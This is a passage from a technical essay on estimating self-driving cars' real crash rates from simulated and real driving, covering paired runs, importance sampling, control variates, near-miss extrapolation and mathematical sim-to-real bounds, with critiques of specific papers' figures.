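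Each simulation started from the car's position, speed and sensor data at the moment a human driver took over from the software, and predicted what the same version of the software would have done next. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user, the recording, which could not react, was replaced with a model of how people brake or swerve, and the simulation was run again to check whether the two still overlapped.

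The simulations produced 29 contacts, in addition to 18 that really happened. The real ones include the only contact in a further 65,000 miles driven without an operator. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries. They counted only the first impact in each simulated collision. In the area's police-reported collisions between vehicles, a more severe second impact follows about 1% of the time, or 5% in fatal crashes.

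Schwall and colleagues acknowledged that the simulation could overcount or undercount collisions. Some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, because the other person might have behaved differently. Some takeovers that led to no contact in simulation might have ended in a real crash, for instance if the other driver had been distracted.

The procedure was more likely to correct a false contact than a missed one, because modelling the other person's reaction could remove a contact that the first check had found but couldn't add one that it had missed. More than 99.9% of takeovers produced no simulated contact, so the 29 contacts imply more than 29,000 takeovers. Most were routine, but if the simulation wrongly cleared even one in a thousand, it missed as many contacts as it found. Nobody can check this, because the operator took over before anyone could see what would have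 happened.

More recent work uses proper paired runs. Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, records its trucks on the highway and recreates the drives in its simulator. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* describes how the company copies one moment of a real drive, lets the simulation run on from there and measures how far the two trucks diverge. Urtasun, who heads the company, defines the resulting score as

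realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

and reports 99.7%. She calls this "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator replicates real driving.

The score is hard to interpret because Urtasun does not specify what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, a truck at 100 kilometres per hour covers 556 metres in 20 seconds, so an average error of 0.3% is 1.7 metres. A truck 2.6 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane has about half a metre on each side. An error of 1.7 metres along the lane may be harmless, but the same error sideways could determine whether the truck passes a parked car or hits it.

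Urtasun presents five drives, which score between 99.0% and 99.8%. All are ordinary highway manoeuvres, such as taking an exit ramp or changing lanes to let traffic merge. She does not say how many runs were made, and she does not compare failures. The scores may well be good evidence that the simulator reproduces routine driving, but a safety case needs evidence about drives that go wrong.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also started from road tests of a full-size car. The researchers took events from an end-to-end policy's drives and re-ran them in simulation, replaying two seconds of each and then letting the policy drive for eight. NVIDIA, where most of the researchers work, identifies the simulator as AlpaSim. The measurements included how far the car strayed from the middle of its lane and how close it came to the nearest road user, and the simulated values correlated strongly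 with the real ones.

A strong correlation still allows large errors. If every simulated gap were 1 metre too wide, the correlation would be perfect, but a real gap of half a metre would appear as a comfortable 1.5 metres. A constant error would not affect the researchers' purpose, which is to use paired runs to narrow an estimate of average real performance. They note that rare extreme outcomes also need measuring, but leave that to other methods.

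A test from November 2026 came closer to the limits of a real car. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, studied a controller for the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Engineers are interested in such manoeuvres as a last resort when braking can't prevent a crash. The controller had succeeded in 90% of trials under the conditions of its development. The researchers ran 1,152 trials in CARLA with different road grip, starting conditions and timing, and only 16.9% met their standard. (This is not an estimate of its success rate on the road, because they also deliberately changed the speed and angle at which the controller switches from one phase to the next.)

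The simulated results were used to choose safe conditions for testing a real Mini Cooper with a steering robot. In two real runs, the car's change of direction, sliding angle and rate of turn relative to its speed matched the simulation, but the forces and the body's roll did not.

The real car reached only 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one 12.8, so the mismatch in forces doesn't show that CARLA is wrong. The sideways force on a curve of the same radius rises with the square of the speed, so it would be about five times higher in the simulated run even if the simulator were perfect. The measurements that did match are also weaker evidence of CARLA's accuracy than they seem, because a slower car puts less strain on its tyres, and tyre models are least accurate at the limit of grip.

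When a mistake could roll the car, it is sensible to run real trials only in conditions that passed in simulation. These trials can reveal conditions that wrongly passed, but not those that wrongly failed. To measure both errors, testers have to try some of the simulated failures in a real car, at lower speed or with soft targets.

Mixed reality offers a safer way to do this at full size. Waabi's *mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of av safety* describes a truck that drives on a test track while the company alters its lidar and camera data to add aggressive drivers, distracted pedestrians or a construction zone whose layout changes. The truck's own brakes and tyres determine whether it stops in time, and nobody gets hurt if it doesn't. Testers still need some runs with a physical stand-in for a pedestrian, such as the dummy on a wheeled cart that researchers used in Wisconsin, to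 find out whether the truck would react the same way.

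## Estimating a real crash rate from simulated and real driving

Paired runs show whether a simulated car and a real one do the same thing in particular situations. To decide whether a policy is safe enough to use, a developer also needs to know how often it will crash on real roads. The most direct way to estimate this rate is to run the policy on those roads and count the crashes.

### Counting crashes in real driving

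Suppose a car has the same small chance r of crashing in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it drives n miles without a crash is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). After n crash-free miles, the 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 3.00/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.00. The operator of a fleet that has driven a million miles without a crash can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that it crashes less than three times per million miles. The rule works for any unit of exposure. For the 24 closed-lane events in Waymo's recalls, none of which ended in a collision, it gives 3/24, or roughly the 12% mentioned earlier.

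Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this rule to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3.00 divided by that rate is 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The rule gives much shorter distances for less serious events, with 3.9 million miles for reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and 1.6 million miles for reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles).

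These distances assume no deaths. If one death occurs, the 3.00 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the fleet needs 435 million miles to support the same claim. Even a car with half the human fatality rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A regulator who required no deaths over that distance would therefore reject many cars that are safer than the drivers they would replace.

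Measuring the rate takes even longer than putting a limit on it. At 95% confidence, the relative error in a count of x events is about 1.96/√x, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Waymo's driverless cars have now driven a distance comparable to the 275 million miles, but only by carrying passengers on public roads before the evidence was complete. The rule also assumes that r stays constant, but a software update or a new city can change it. The human benchmark is uncertain too, because some crashes are never reported. To allow for these, Kalra and Paddock give an alternative estimate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported figure.

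### Making dangerous situations more frequent

Simulated miles are easy to generate, but in ordinary simulation nearly all of them are uneventful. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated a car crossing an intersection with one other vehicle present. In the safest of their four scenarios, 707 million runs produced 1,028 crashes.

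Importance sampling avoids most of this waste. The tester makes dangerous situations more frequent in the simulator than in normal traffic, then gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one drive out of 1,000, and the policy crashes in 10% of those drives and never otherwise. The policy's true crash rate is one per 10,000 drives. A tester who simulates 10,000 ordinary drives expects one crash and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

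Now suppose the tester includes a sharp cut-in in half of the 10,000 drives. About 500 of them end in a crash. Since cut-ins are 500 times as frequent as normal, each crash counts as 0.002 of a crash. The weighted total is 500 × 0.002 = 1 crash per 10,000 drives, which is the correct rate. Chance typically changes this total by about 0.04, compared with about 1 for the ordinary count. Ordinary simulation would need about 526 times as many drives to be equally precise.

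In general, for n simulated drives,

estimated crash rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = pᵢ/qᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the probability of that drive in the model of normal traffic, and qᵢ is its probability in the altered traffic. When other vehicles make many decisions during a drive, the weight is the product of the ratios for all those decisions.

The tester has to guess which situations are dangerous, and a wrong guess can make the method much less efficient. Suppose the policy in the example also crashes in one out of 100,000 ordinary drives, so its true rate is 1.1 per 10,000. The altered test includes only 5,000 ordinary drives, and there is a 95% chance that none of them ends in a crash. The estimate is then about 1.0, which is slightly too low. If one does crash, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 3. The estimate is still right on average,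 but the method is now only about five times as efficient as ordinary simulation, down from 526 times.

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, fitted probability curves to about 174,000 lane changes recorded in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which the car behind was closing on the one that moved in front of it. Their simulated car had adaptive cruise control and an emergency braking system modelled on a 2011 Volvo's. Estimating its crash rate to within 20%, with 80% confidence, took 4,020 simulated miles. Ordinary driving would have taken 47.1 million miles, about 11,700 times as many.

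Much of the speedup came from leaving out the driving between lane changes. The 47.1 million miles include about 7.6 miles of driving for each lane change, while the 4,020 miles cover only the lane changes themselves. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the rate of near misses. For that estimate, importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16, but the distance fell by a factor of nearly 2,800. If the simulated lane changes in the crash estimate were about as long as those in the near-miss estimate, importance sampling itself made the crash estimate about 70 times faster.

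Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, made a like-for-like comparison of testing with and without importance sampling. They simulated a car overtaking two others, one of which might cut in, for up to 20 seconds per test. Importance sampling reduced the number of tests needed from 121 million to 6.76 million, a factor of 18. Because a lucky order of results can make a method look fast, they also reshuffled the results 200 times and found an average reduction by a factor of 14.

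### A crash rate in simulated traffic

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) used importance sampling to estimate the crash rate of a complete driving system, the open-source Autoware.Universe. The system drove in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, among vehicles that occasionally made dangerous manoeuvres. The estimated rate was one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan.

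The researchers had also tested the software in a set of fixed scenarios, where it hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 78 of 99 runs. They deliberately chose more of the risky cases and did not reweight these results, so the figure does not estimate how often the car would hit such pedestrians on real roads.

The reweighted figure is still a crash rate in simulated traffic. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), explains that each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle for a while. The same researchers adjusted these chances to bring the frequency of each type of crash close to real statistics. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

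This agreement is fairly weak evidence that the traffic is realistic, though Liu and colleagues take it as confirmation, because a model tuned to crash statistics ought to match them. It also concerns people driving among other people, and they may make different mistakes around a car that stops unexpectedly, as Autoware did at some roundabouts. The researchers also drove a real car with the software at Mcity, but only to show that the method could work on a physical track, so they have no real crash rate to compare with the simulated one.

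*TeraSim* (2025), which introduces the simulator they used, calls its estimates unbiased but says their accuracy depends on how well the simulated traffic represents real driving. "Unbiased" here means correct on average for the simulated traffic. If real drivers in the earlier example cut in sharply in one drive out of 500 instead of one in 1,000, the policy's real crash rate is twice the estimate, and if they do so in one out of 2,000, it is half. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

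### Using simulation to correct a real average

An estimate that reflects real roads has to include some data from real driving. Sim2Val, which Luo and colleagues tested on a full-size car, uses simulation to correct an average measured in real driving for chance variation.

Suppose a developer drives 100 scenarios on real roads and the car's closest distance to another vehicle averages 10 metres. In simulation, the same 100 scenarios average 11 metres, but thousands of other scenarios average 10. The 100 scenarios were probably easier than usual, so the developer lowers the real-road estimate from 10 metres to about 9. A constant error in the simulated distances would not affect this correction, because it would shift both simulated averages equally.

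This is an example of a control variate, a second measurement that helps to remove chance variation from the first. The estimator is

estimate = F + β(G′ − G)

Here F is the average real result in n paired runs, G is the average simulated result in the same n scenarios, and G′ is the average simulated result in k further scenarios that nobody drove for real. The number β sets how far a difference in simulation should move the real average. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate (the square of its typical error) is

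variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

where σ²/n is the variance from the real runs alone and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If ρ is 0, simulation doesn't help. If ρ is 1, the variance is σ²/(n + k), as if every simulated run had been a real one. The developer needs the paired runs to estimate ρ and β, because they are the only runs in which both results are known.

Luo and colleagues had 138 paired intersection events and 781 more that they ran only in simulation. For the average closest distance to another vehicle, the correction lowered the variance by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 events to reach the same precision. The upper limit was the equivalent of 919 real events (138 + 781), so the simulated runs added nearly as much precision as real ones would have. On curved roads, with 75 pairs, the variance for the same measurement fell by 69.5%.

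The reported correlation at intersections, 0.995, doesn't quite fit the other numbers. By the formula, it should have reduced the variance by 84.1%, making the pairs equivalent to about 870 real events. The reported reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.988. The discrepancy makes little practical difference.

NVIDIA cites the experiment as evidence that its simulator is realistic enough to improve real-world validation. This is true for average distances over a few seconds, though the short simulations probably helped keep the simulated results close to the real ones. The method also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the driving the car will do. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect data in places they find interesting or dangerous, and the estimate then applies to those places.

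When the raw correlation is weak, Luo and colleagues train a small neural network, which they call a metric correlator function, to predict the real result from the simulated results and a description of the scenario. They didn't need it for the real car, where the correlations were already above 0.9, so the 807 figure doesn't depend on it. They used it to predict results in one kind of simulation from another. For one measure of how far a planned path strays, matching the precision of 715 compute-intensive simulations took 350 pairs without the network and 303 with it.

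The network helped less with a four-legged robot, the only other case with real measurements. Simulated and real errors in the robot's speed had a correlation of only 0.07, which the network raised to 0.62. But training the network used 40 or 50 of the 200 real runs, leaving fewer for the estimate, and the variance fell by at most 6%. Luo and colleagues equate this with having 38% more real tests. A 6% reduction in variance is equivalent to only about 6% more tests, and the higher figure seems to leave out the runs used for training.

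### Why crashes are harder to estimate

A simulator that predicts distances well may still be poor at predicting which drives end in a crash. Suppose the real and simulated cars each crash in a small share p of scenarios, but simulation reproduces only half of the real crashes, and the other half of its own are false alarms. Both cars then crash in a share p/2 of scenarios, and the correlation is

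ρ = (p/2 − p²)/(p − p²) ≈ 0.5

The square of 0.5 is 0.25, so even unlimited simulation can reduce the variance by at most a quarter. A developer who needed 8.8 billion real miles would still need 6.6 billion.

When crashes are rare, ρ² is roughly the share of real crashes that simulation reproduces multiplied by the share of simulated crashes that also happen in reality. The table shows how this affects the amount of real driving needed.

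| Real crashes that simulation reproduces | Simulated crashes that happen in reality | Largest saving in real driving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

A simulator that reproduces every real crash but adds nine false ones for each helps as little as one that misses nine out of ten real crashes. A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee a large saving either. In the previous section's invented table of 100 paired runs, simulation and reality agreed 92 times, but the correlation is 0.29 and the largest possible saving is less than 9%.

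There may be no real crashes among the pairs. Every real result is then 0, so the correlation is undefined, and the formulas give 0 for β, the estimated crash rate and its apparent error. The zero-failure rule reflects the uncertainty better. If none of 138 paired events contained a crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate would be 3/138, or about 2% per event, which is far too high to show that a car is safe.

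A developer could instead fix β at 1, trusting the simulator to be right about each crash. But when half the real crashes don't occur in simulation and half the simulated crashes don't occur in real driving, the variance is slightly higher than with real driving alone. If neither the real nor the simulated car crashes in any of the pairs, the estimate is the crash rate in the extra simulations, so the developer ends up relying on the simulator despite paying for real tests.

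Control variates can work for crashes if the tests produce plenty of them. Yang and colleagues applied them to simulated overtaking after importance sampling had made crashes frequent. This reduced the number of tests needed by a further factor of 11, or seven on average over the reshuffled results, but they were still estimating a crash rate in simulated traffic. To get closer to a real crash rate, a developer could stage dangerous scenarios on a test track with soft targets, run each one in simulation too, and reweight the pairs by how often the scenarios occur on real roads. Luo and colleagues suggest treating deliberately chosen tests as a form of importance sampling. The weights would require data from real traffic, but counting sharp cut-ins takes much less driving than counting the crashes they cause.

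### Near misses

A developer can also measure close calls, which are more common than crashes. One measure is time to collision, which is two seconds for a car 20 metres behind another and travelling 10 metres per second faster. Another is post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, such as the 0.8 seconds between a cyclist clearing a car's path and the car getting there.

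Each measure misses some dangers. A car that follows two metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, because the gap isn't closing, but it can't stop in time if the car in front brakes hard. Liu and colleagues therefore also list measures such as stopping distance and sideways clearance. They treat very wide margins as a fault too, partly because of the risk of rear-end crashes.

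To estimate a crash rate from near misses, the developer has to assume a stable relationship between the two. Suppose a policy has 1,000 near misses for every crash, and a new version has half as many near misses. The developer may conclude that crashes also halved, but that is reasonable only if the update reduced both in the same proportion.

The lane-change study by Zhao and colleagues allows a partial check, since it estimated both near misses and crashes for the same simulated car. A near miss meant that the car entered a zone around the other vehicle that reached 30 feet behind that vehicle's bumper. The sample sizes they needed imply about 1,000 near misses per crash. But near misses and crashes had different causes. Searching for the conditions that best produced near misses mainly shortened the gap between the vehicles, while searching for those that best produced crashes mainly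 shortened the time to collision, which also triggered the car's emergency brakes.

A policy that kept larger gaps could have far fewer near misses without avoiding many crashes. Disabling the emergency brakes would add crashes but leave the number of near misses about the same. The ratio of 1,000 near misses to one crash applies to one modelled car in one kind of traffic, and a developer who used it for another policy could badly overestimate or underestimate that policy's crash rate.

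Predicting deaths from minor crashes requires the same assumption. RAND's figures work out to one death per 174 reported crashes among human drivers. A policy that rarely drives fast but often fails to detect cyclists could have a very different ratio.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory gives a more principled way to estimate crashes from near misses. It uses how close the near misses came, instead of assuming a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes. If many near misses are at 0.8 seconds, fewer at 0.5 and very few at 0.2, the developer can fit a curve to the decline and extend it to zero, where the two road users collide.

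The theory supplies the shape of the curve. For a wide range of measurements, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

The scale s sets how quickly the curve falls at first, and the shape ξ determines how it behaves far from the threshold. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/s). Extreme values are more common than under this exponential when ξ is positive and rarer when ξ is negative, in which case values beyond some point are impossible.

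Suppose a policy makes 10,000 crossings without a crash, and the post-encroachment time is below one second in 100 of them. For each of these near misses, let y be one second minus the post-encroachment time, so a crash corresponds to y = 1. With s = 0.15 seconds, the estimated crash rate depends on ξ as follows.

| Shape ξ | Share of near misses that become crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.0017% | 1 in 5.9 million crossings |
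| 0 | 0.13% | 1 in 79,000 crossings |
| 0.1 | 0.60% | 1 in 17,000 crossings |

With 100 near misses, the typical error in ξ is about 0.1, so the data aren't enough to distinguish these three rates, even though the highest is more than 350 times the lowest. Counting the closest near misses isn't enough either, because the three curves predict that about two, four or six of the 100 will be below half a second, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

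With more data, such as 1,000 near misses from 100,000 crossings, the typical error in ξ falls to about 0.03. If the best estimate is 0 and s stays the same, the crash rate is probably between 1 in 44,000 and 1 in 170,000. Counting crashes in the same crossings would be much less informative, since the developer would expect only one or two.

The curve can be hard to choose even with plenty of data. Zhao and colleagues found that a Pareto curve and an exponential curve fitted the inverse time to collision in their recorded lane changes about equally well, and they chose the exponential for simplicity. The two curves may be nearly identical for ordinary lane changes but differ greatly at the far end, where the crashes are. Zhao and colleagues' importance sampling estimate also depends on this choice, because it uses the fitted curves to model normal traffic.

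Extrapolation also assumes that a crash is an extreme case of whatever causes the near misses. This is plausible for a policy that sometimes brakes a little late, since braking later still would cause a collision. But if the cameras occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian, the car doesn't brake, and its near misses with pedestrians it did detect contain almost no information about how often that happens. Extrapolation can also overestimate the crash rate when a policy controls the car very precisely and passes parked vehicles at a steady 30 centimetres. This produces thousands of apparent near misses, and a curve fitted to them may predict too many crashes.

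## Mathematical bounds on real cost

Estimates show roughly where a policy's real crash rate lies. A mathematical bound gives a ceiling instead: if its assumptions hold, the policy's real cost can't be higher. (Some ceilings hold only with a stated probability.) Most bounds of this kind have the form

real cost ≤ simulated cost + allowance for the reality gap

Suppose the cost budget is one crash in 5,000 trips, or 0.0002, and a policy crashes in one simulated trip out of 10,000, or 0.0001. The bound shows that the policy meets its budget only if the allowance is at most 0.0001. A larger allowance doesn't mean the policy is dangerous, since its true cost may be far below the ceiling. According to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), researchers get the allowance either by assuming a limit on the gap or by measuring the gap in paired trials.

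### How small errors add up

The classical bound is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh in 2002. It is based on the simulator's error in predicting a single step. For each state and action, every possible next state has a probability in the simulator and a probability in the real world. The error is measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. If the simulated car skids 1% of the time and the real one 1.1%, the probabilities of skidding and of not skidding each differ by 0.001, so the distance is 0.001. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states and actions.

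Now start a simulated car and a real car in the same state, with the same policy. Their next-state probabilities overlap by at least 1 − ε, so their random outcomes can be matched up to put both cars in the same next state with at least that probability. The same holds at every later step for as long as they stay together. After t steps, the chance that they have separated is at most tε. If a step costs between 0 and 1, their expected costs at step t therefore differ by at most tε. Adding up these differences with a discount factor γ gives

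γε + 2γ²ε + 3γ³ε + … = γε / (1 − γ)²

and so

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + γε / (1 − γ)²

where C_real(π) and C_sim(π) are the policy's real and simulated costs. If a step can cost more than 1, the allowance grows in proportion.

*Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) uses this convention. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) doesn't halve the sum of the differences, so its formula has an extra 2 in the denominator. Putting an error measured one way into the other formula introduces a factor-of-two mistake.

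With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the allowance is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. This is below the highest possible cost of 100, so the bound can rule out some costs, but the allowance is about 50,000 times the budget of one crash in 5,000 trips.

The derivation slightly overcounts, because cars that have already separated can't separate again. Lobel and Parr replace tε with 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which lowers the allowance to 9.0, and they prove that no lower allowance holds without extra assumptions. Their proof constructs a case that reaches this allowance. In driving terms, the simulated car always stays on the road, while the real one has a 0.001 chance at each step of sliding into a ditch where every later step has a cost of 1, so the simulated cost is 0 and the real cost is 9.0.

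If a crash adds a cost of 1 only once and ends the drive, the allowance shrinks to γε/(1 − γ), or 0.099, which is still about 500 times the budget. Reducing the allowance to 0.0001 would require a simulator with an ε of about one in a million.

Discounting also makes this figure look better than it is, because a crash 30 seconds away counts only 5% as much as an immediate one. Without discounting, the allowance for the chance of a crash is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ for a trip of n steps. With ε = 0.001 and ten steps a second, the allowance is 26% for a 30-second trip and more than 99% for a ten-minute one.

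*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives a version of the bound that uses the simulator's average error over the states a policy visits in simulation, rather than its worst error in any state, and adds a term for differences in starting states. Errors in simulating ice therefore don't loosen the bound for a policy that only drives in summer. But the average error still has to be tiny, and confirming an error of one in a million takes millions of real observations.

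### Errors measured by distance

Total variation does not depend on how far apart two outcomes are. If the simulator always puts the car exactly one millimetre too far left, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the error were 100 metres. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about a training algorithm, uses the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the smallest average distance by which the simulated outcomes must be moved to turn them into the real ones, which is one millimetre in the first case.

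For a simulator with fixed settings, their bound is

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + γL / (1 − γ) × W

Here W is the average Wasserstein distance over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, with later steps counting for less. L is the Lipschitz constant, the most the expected future real-world cost can change when the state changes by one unit. If the developer randomizes the simulator's settings, the simulated cost and W are averages over those settings too.

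The proof adds up the effects of each prediction error. An error that moves the next state by some distance changes the expected future cost by at most L times that distance. The discount weights on the steps sum to γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99.

Suppose the simulator's predicted positions are off by an average of one millimetre per step, and moving the car by a metre changes its expected future cost by at most 0.01. The allowance for simulator error is then 99 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.001, so a policy with a simulated cost of 0.0005 has a real cost of at most about 0.0015.

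L must be at least as large as the steepest rate of change in expected cost anywhere, so a value of 0.01 may be reasonable on an empty road but too small near an obstacle. If the expected cost rises from 0 to 1 over the last ten centimetres before a parked car, L is at least 10 per metre. The allowance is then 0.99, and the bound would allow a crash on almost every trip.

A collision flag is even harder to fit into this bound, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at contact. A car standing one millimetre from a wall may have an expected cost near 0, while a car touching the wall has a cost of 1, so L must be at least about 1,000 per metre. At a tenth of a millimetre, that minimum rises to about 10,000, and no finite value is large enough for every distance. Random variation in the car's movements makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it, since a car about to touch the wall may still miss it.

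A developer can replace the crash flag with a cost that rises linearly from 0 at 50 centimetres to 1 at contact, a slope of 2 per metre. This cost is never lower than the flag, so an upper bound on it is also an upper bound on crashes. However, it is 0.4 when the car passes a parked vehicle at 30 centimetres, even if the pass is safe. The expected future cost may still change abruptly, for example where a few centimetres determine whether the car pulls out ahead of a lorry or waits.

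As and colleagues acknowledge that estimating L and W requires data from the real system, so their training algorithm uses a substitute computed from simulations. Their proof also has a small mismatch, because it measures smoothness by adding up the changes in all the state variables but discrepancy by straight-line distance. With ten state variables, using the same distance for both could raise the allowance by a factor of up to about three.

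They also give an example in which a small difference between simulation and reality puts a policy over budget. The policy makes one choice, which leads either to a state that costs 1 at every later step or to a harmless one. Suppose the choice with the higher reward leads to the costly state 51% of the time in simulation and 52% in reality. With γ = 0.99, its expected cost is 50.49 in simulation and 51.48 in reality. If the budget is exactly 50.49, a policy trained in simulation will make that choice and exceed the budget in reality. The Wasserstein bound gives the exact allowance needed, 0.99, but calculating it requires knowing the real probabilities.

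### Fitting the error from samples

Another approach is to measure the prediction error in many states and fit a function that stays above it. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do this for systems with random behaviour. They measure the gap between a simple set of equations and a detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality, and leave measurements on real systems to future work.

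Their method has four steps:

1. Cover the range of possible states with a grid, so that every state is within a distance r of a grid point.
2. At each grid point, run the simulator many times with each possible input, average the next states, and compare the average with what the equations predict.
3. Find the lowest function q(x, u) of the state x and input u that stays above all the measured gaps by a small margin.
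4. Add Lr to cover the states between grid points, where L limits how fast the gap and the fitted function can change, and add δ for chance errors in the averages.

The result is a simulation-gap function, q(x, u) + Lr + δ. An engineer can then use the simple equations to design a controller that tolerates errors up to this size.

The confidence statement comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If one run has variance V, the average of N runs is off by more than δ with probability at most V/(δ²N).

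In the main case study, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot had to reach a target in a simulated area four metres square without hitting obstacles. The researchers used a grid distance of 0.017, 441 combinations of speed and turning rate, and 1,000 runs for each combination at each grid point. Covering every position and heading this finely would take nearly 5 million states, or about 2 trillion runs, far too many for one desktop computer to complete in the 8.7 hours of data collection they report. They may have varied only the robot's heading, because it moves the same way everywhere on a flat floor.

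The controller had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point. An earlier method, introduced in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024), ignores randomness, and a controller based on it had 44 collisions. In the second case study, the new controller kept a simulated pendulum's average path within a safe range, but the earlier one did not. The stated confidence was 95.95% for the robot and 93.8% for the pendulum.

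These confidence figures are doubtful. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a large error at one state and input, but the proof applies the same probability to all states and inputs at once. If each of 1,000 independent averages has a 0.3% chance of being too far off, there is a 95% chance that at least one is. A sharper inequality might repair the proof. Some of the printed numbers are also inconsistent. The variances given for the robot imply a confidence of about 57%, not 95.95%, and the ceiling on its position error is 11 centimetres per step, although at top speed it moves only one centimetre in that time.

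The guarantee also covers only the average path. If half the runs drift off the left side of the road and half off the right, the average path stays in the middle. The 1,000 runs without a collision are better evidence. By the zero-failure rule, the collision rate for that starting point in that simulator is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap between simulation and hardware on small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. Their upper bound on the gap holds with at least a specified probability, but it is a single number, so it can't be tighter in states where the simulator is more accurate.

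Grids also become impractical with more variables. Describing the positions and velocities of a car and four neighbours on a flat road takes 20 numbers. A grid with only ten values for each number would have 10²⁰ points.

### Bounds from ranked errors

Conformal prediction bounds prediction error without a grid or a smoothness assumption. Suppose a program predicts how close a car will come to the edge of its lane, and a developer has recorded the program's errors on 199 drives. If the next drive comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 200 errors, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 190th smallest recorded error, whatever the distribution of errors.

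*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) tested this in the CARLA driving simulator. Two neural networks steered a car around a long left-hand bend, with random disturbances and starting positions. The researchers recorded 1,000 drives for each network, using 700 to train a predictor and 200 to rank its errors. The predictor was meant to warn during a drive that the car might break a rule such as staying in its lane. The guarantee covers more drives around the same simulated bend under the same conditions, but not drives on a real road. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), which used simulated racing cars and model cars, says one reason for staying in simulation is that real datasets rarely contain many safety violations.

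The number of drives limits how small a failure rate the method can certify. With 200 ranked drives, the limit is one in 201. Certifying one in 5,000 takes at least 4,999 drives.

Long drives need more data if the developer ranks the errors at each step separately. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes the simplest way to combine the steps, adding up their failure probabilities. Keeping the total within 5% over 300 steps limits each step to a failure probability of one in 6,000, which requires at least 5,999 drives. Ranking each drive by its largest error instead requires only 19 drives, though the resulting margin may be wide.

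In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) carry a guarantee from simulation to reality by assuming a limit on how much the probabilities of whole simulated and real runs differ. For example, if the total variation distance is at most 0.02, an event with a 5% chance in simulation has at most a 7% chance in reality. They tested the method on simulated drone swarms and note that the limit is often not known exactly. Small errors add up here too, since 0.001 per step can grow to 0.26 over a drive of 300 steps.

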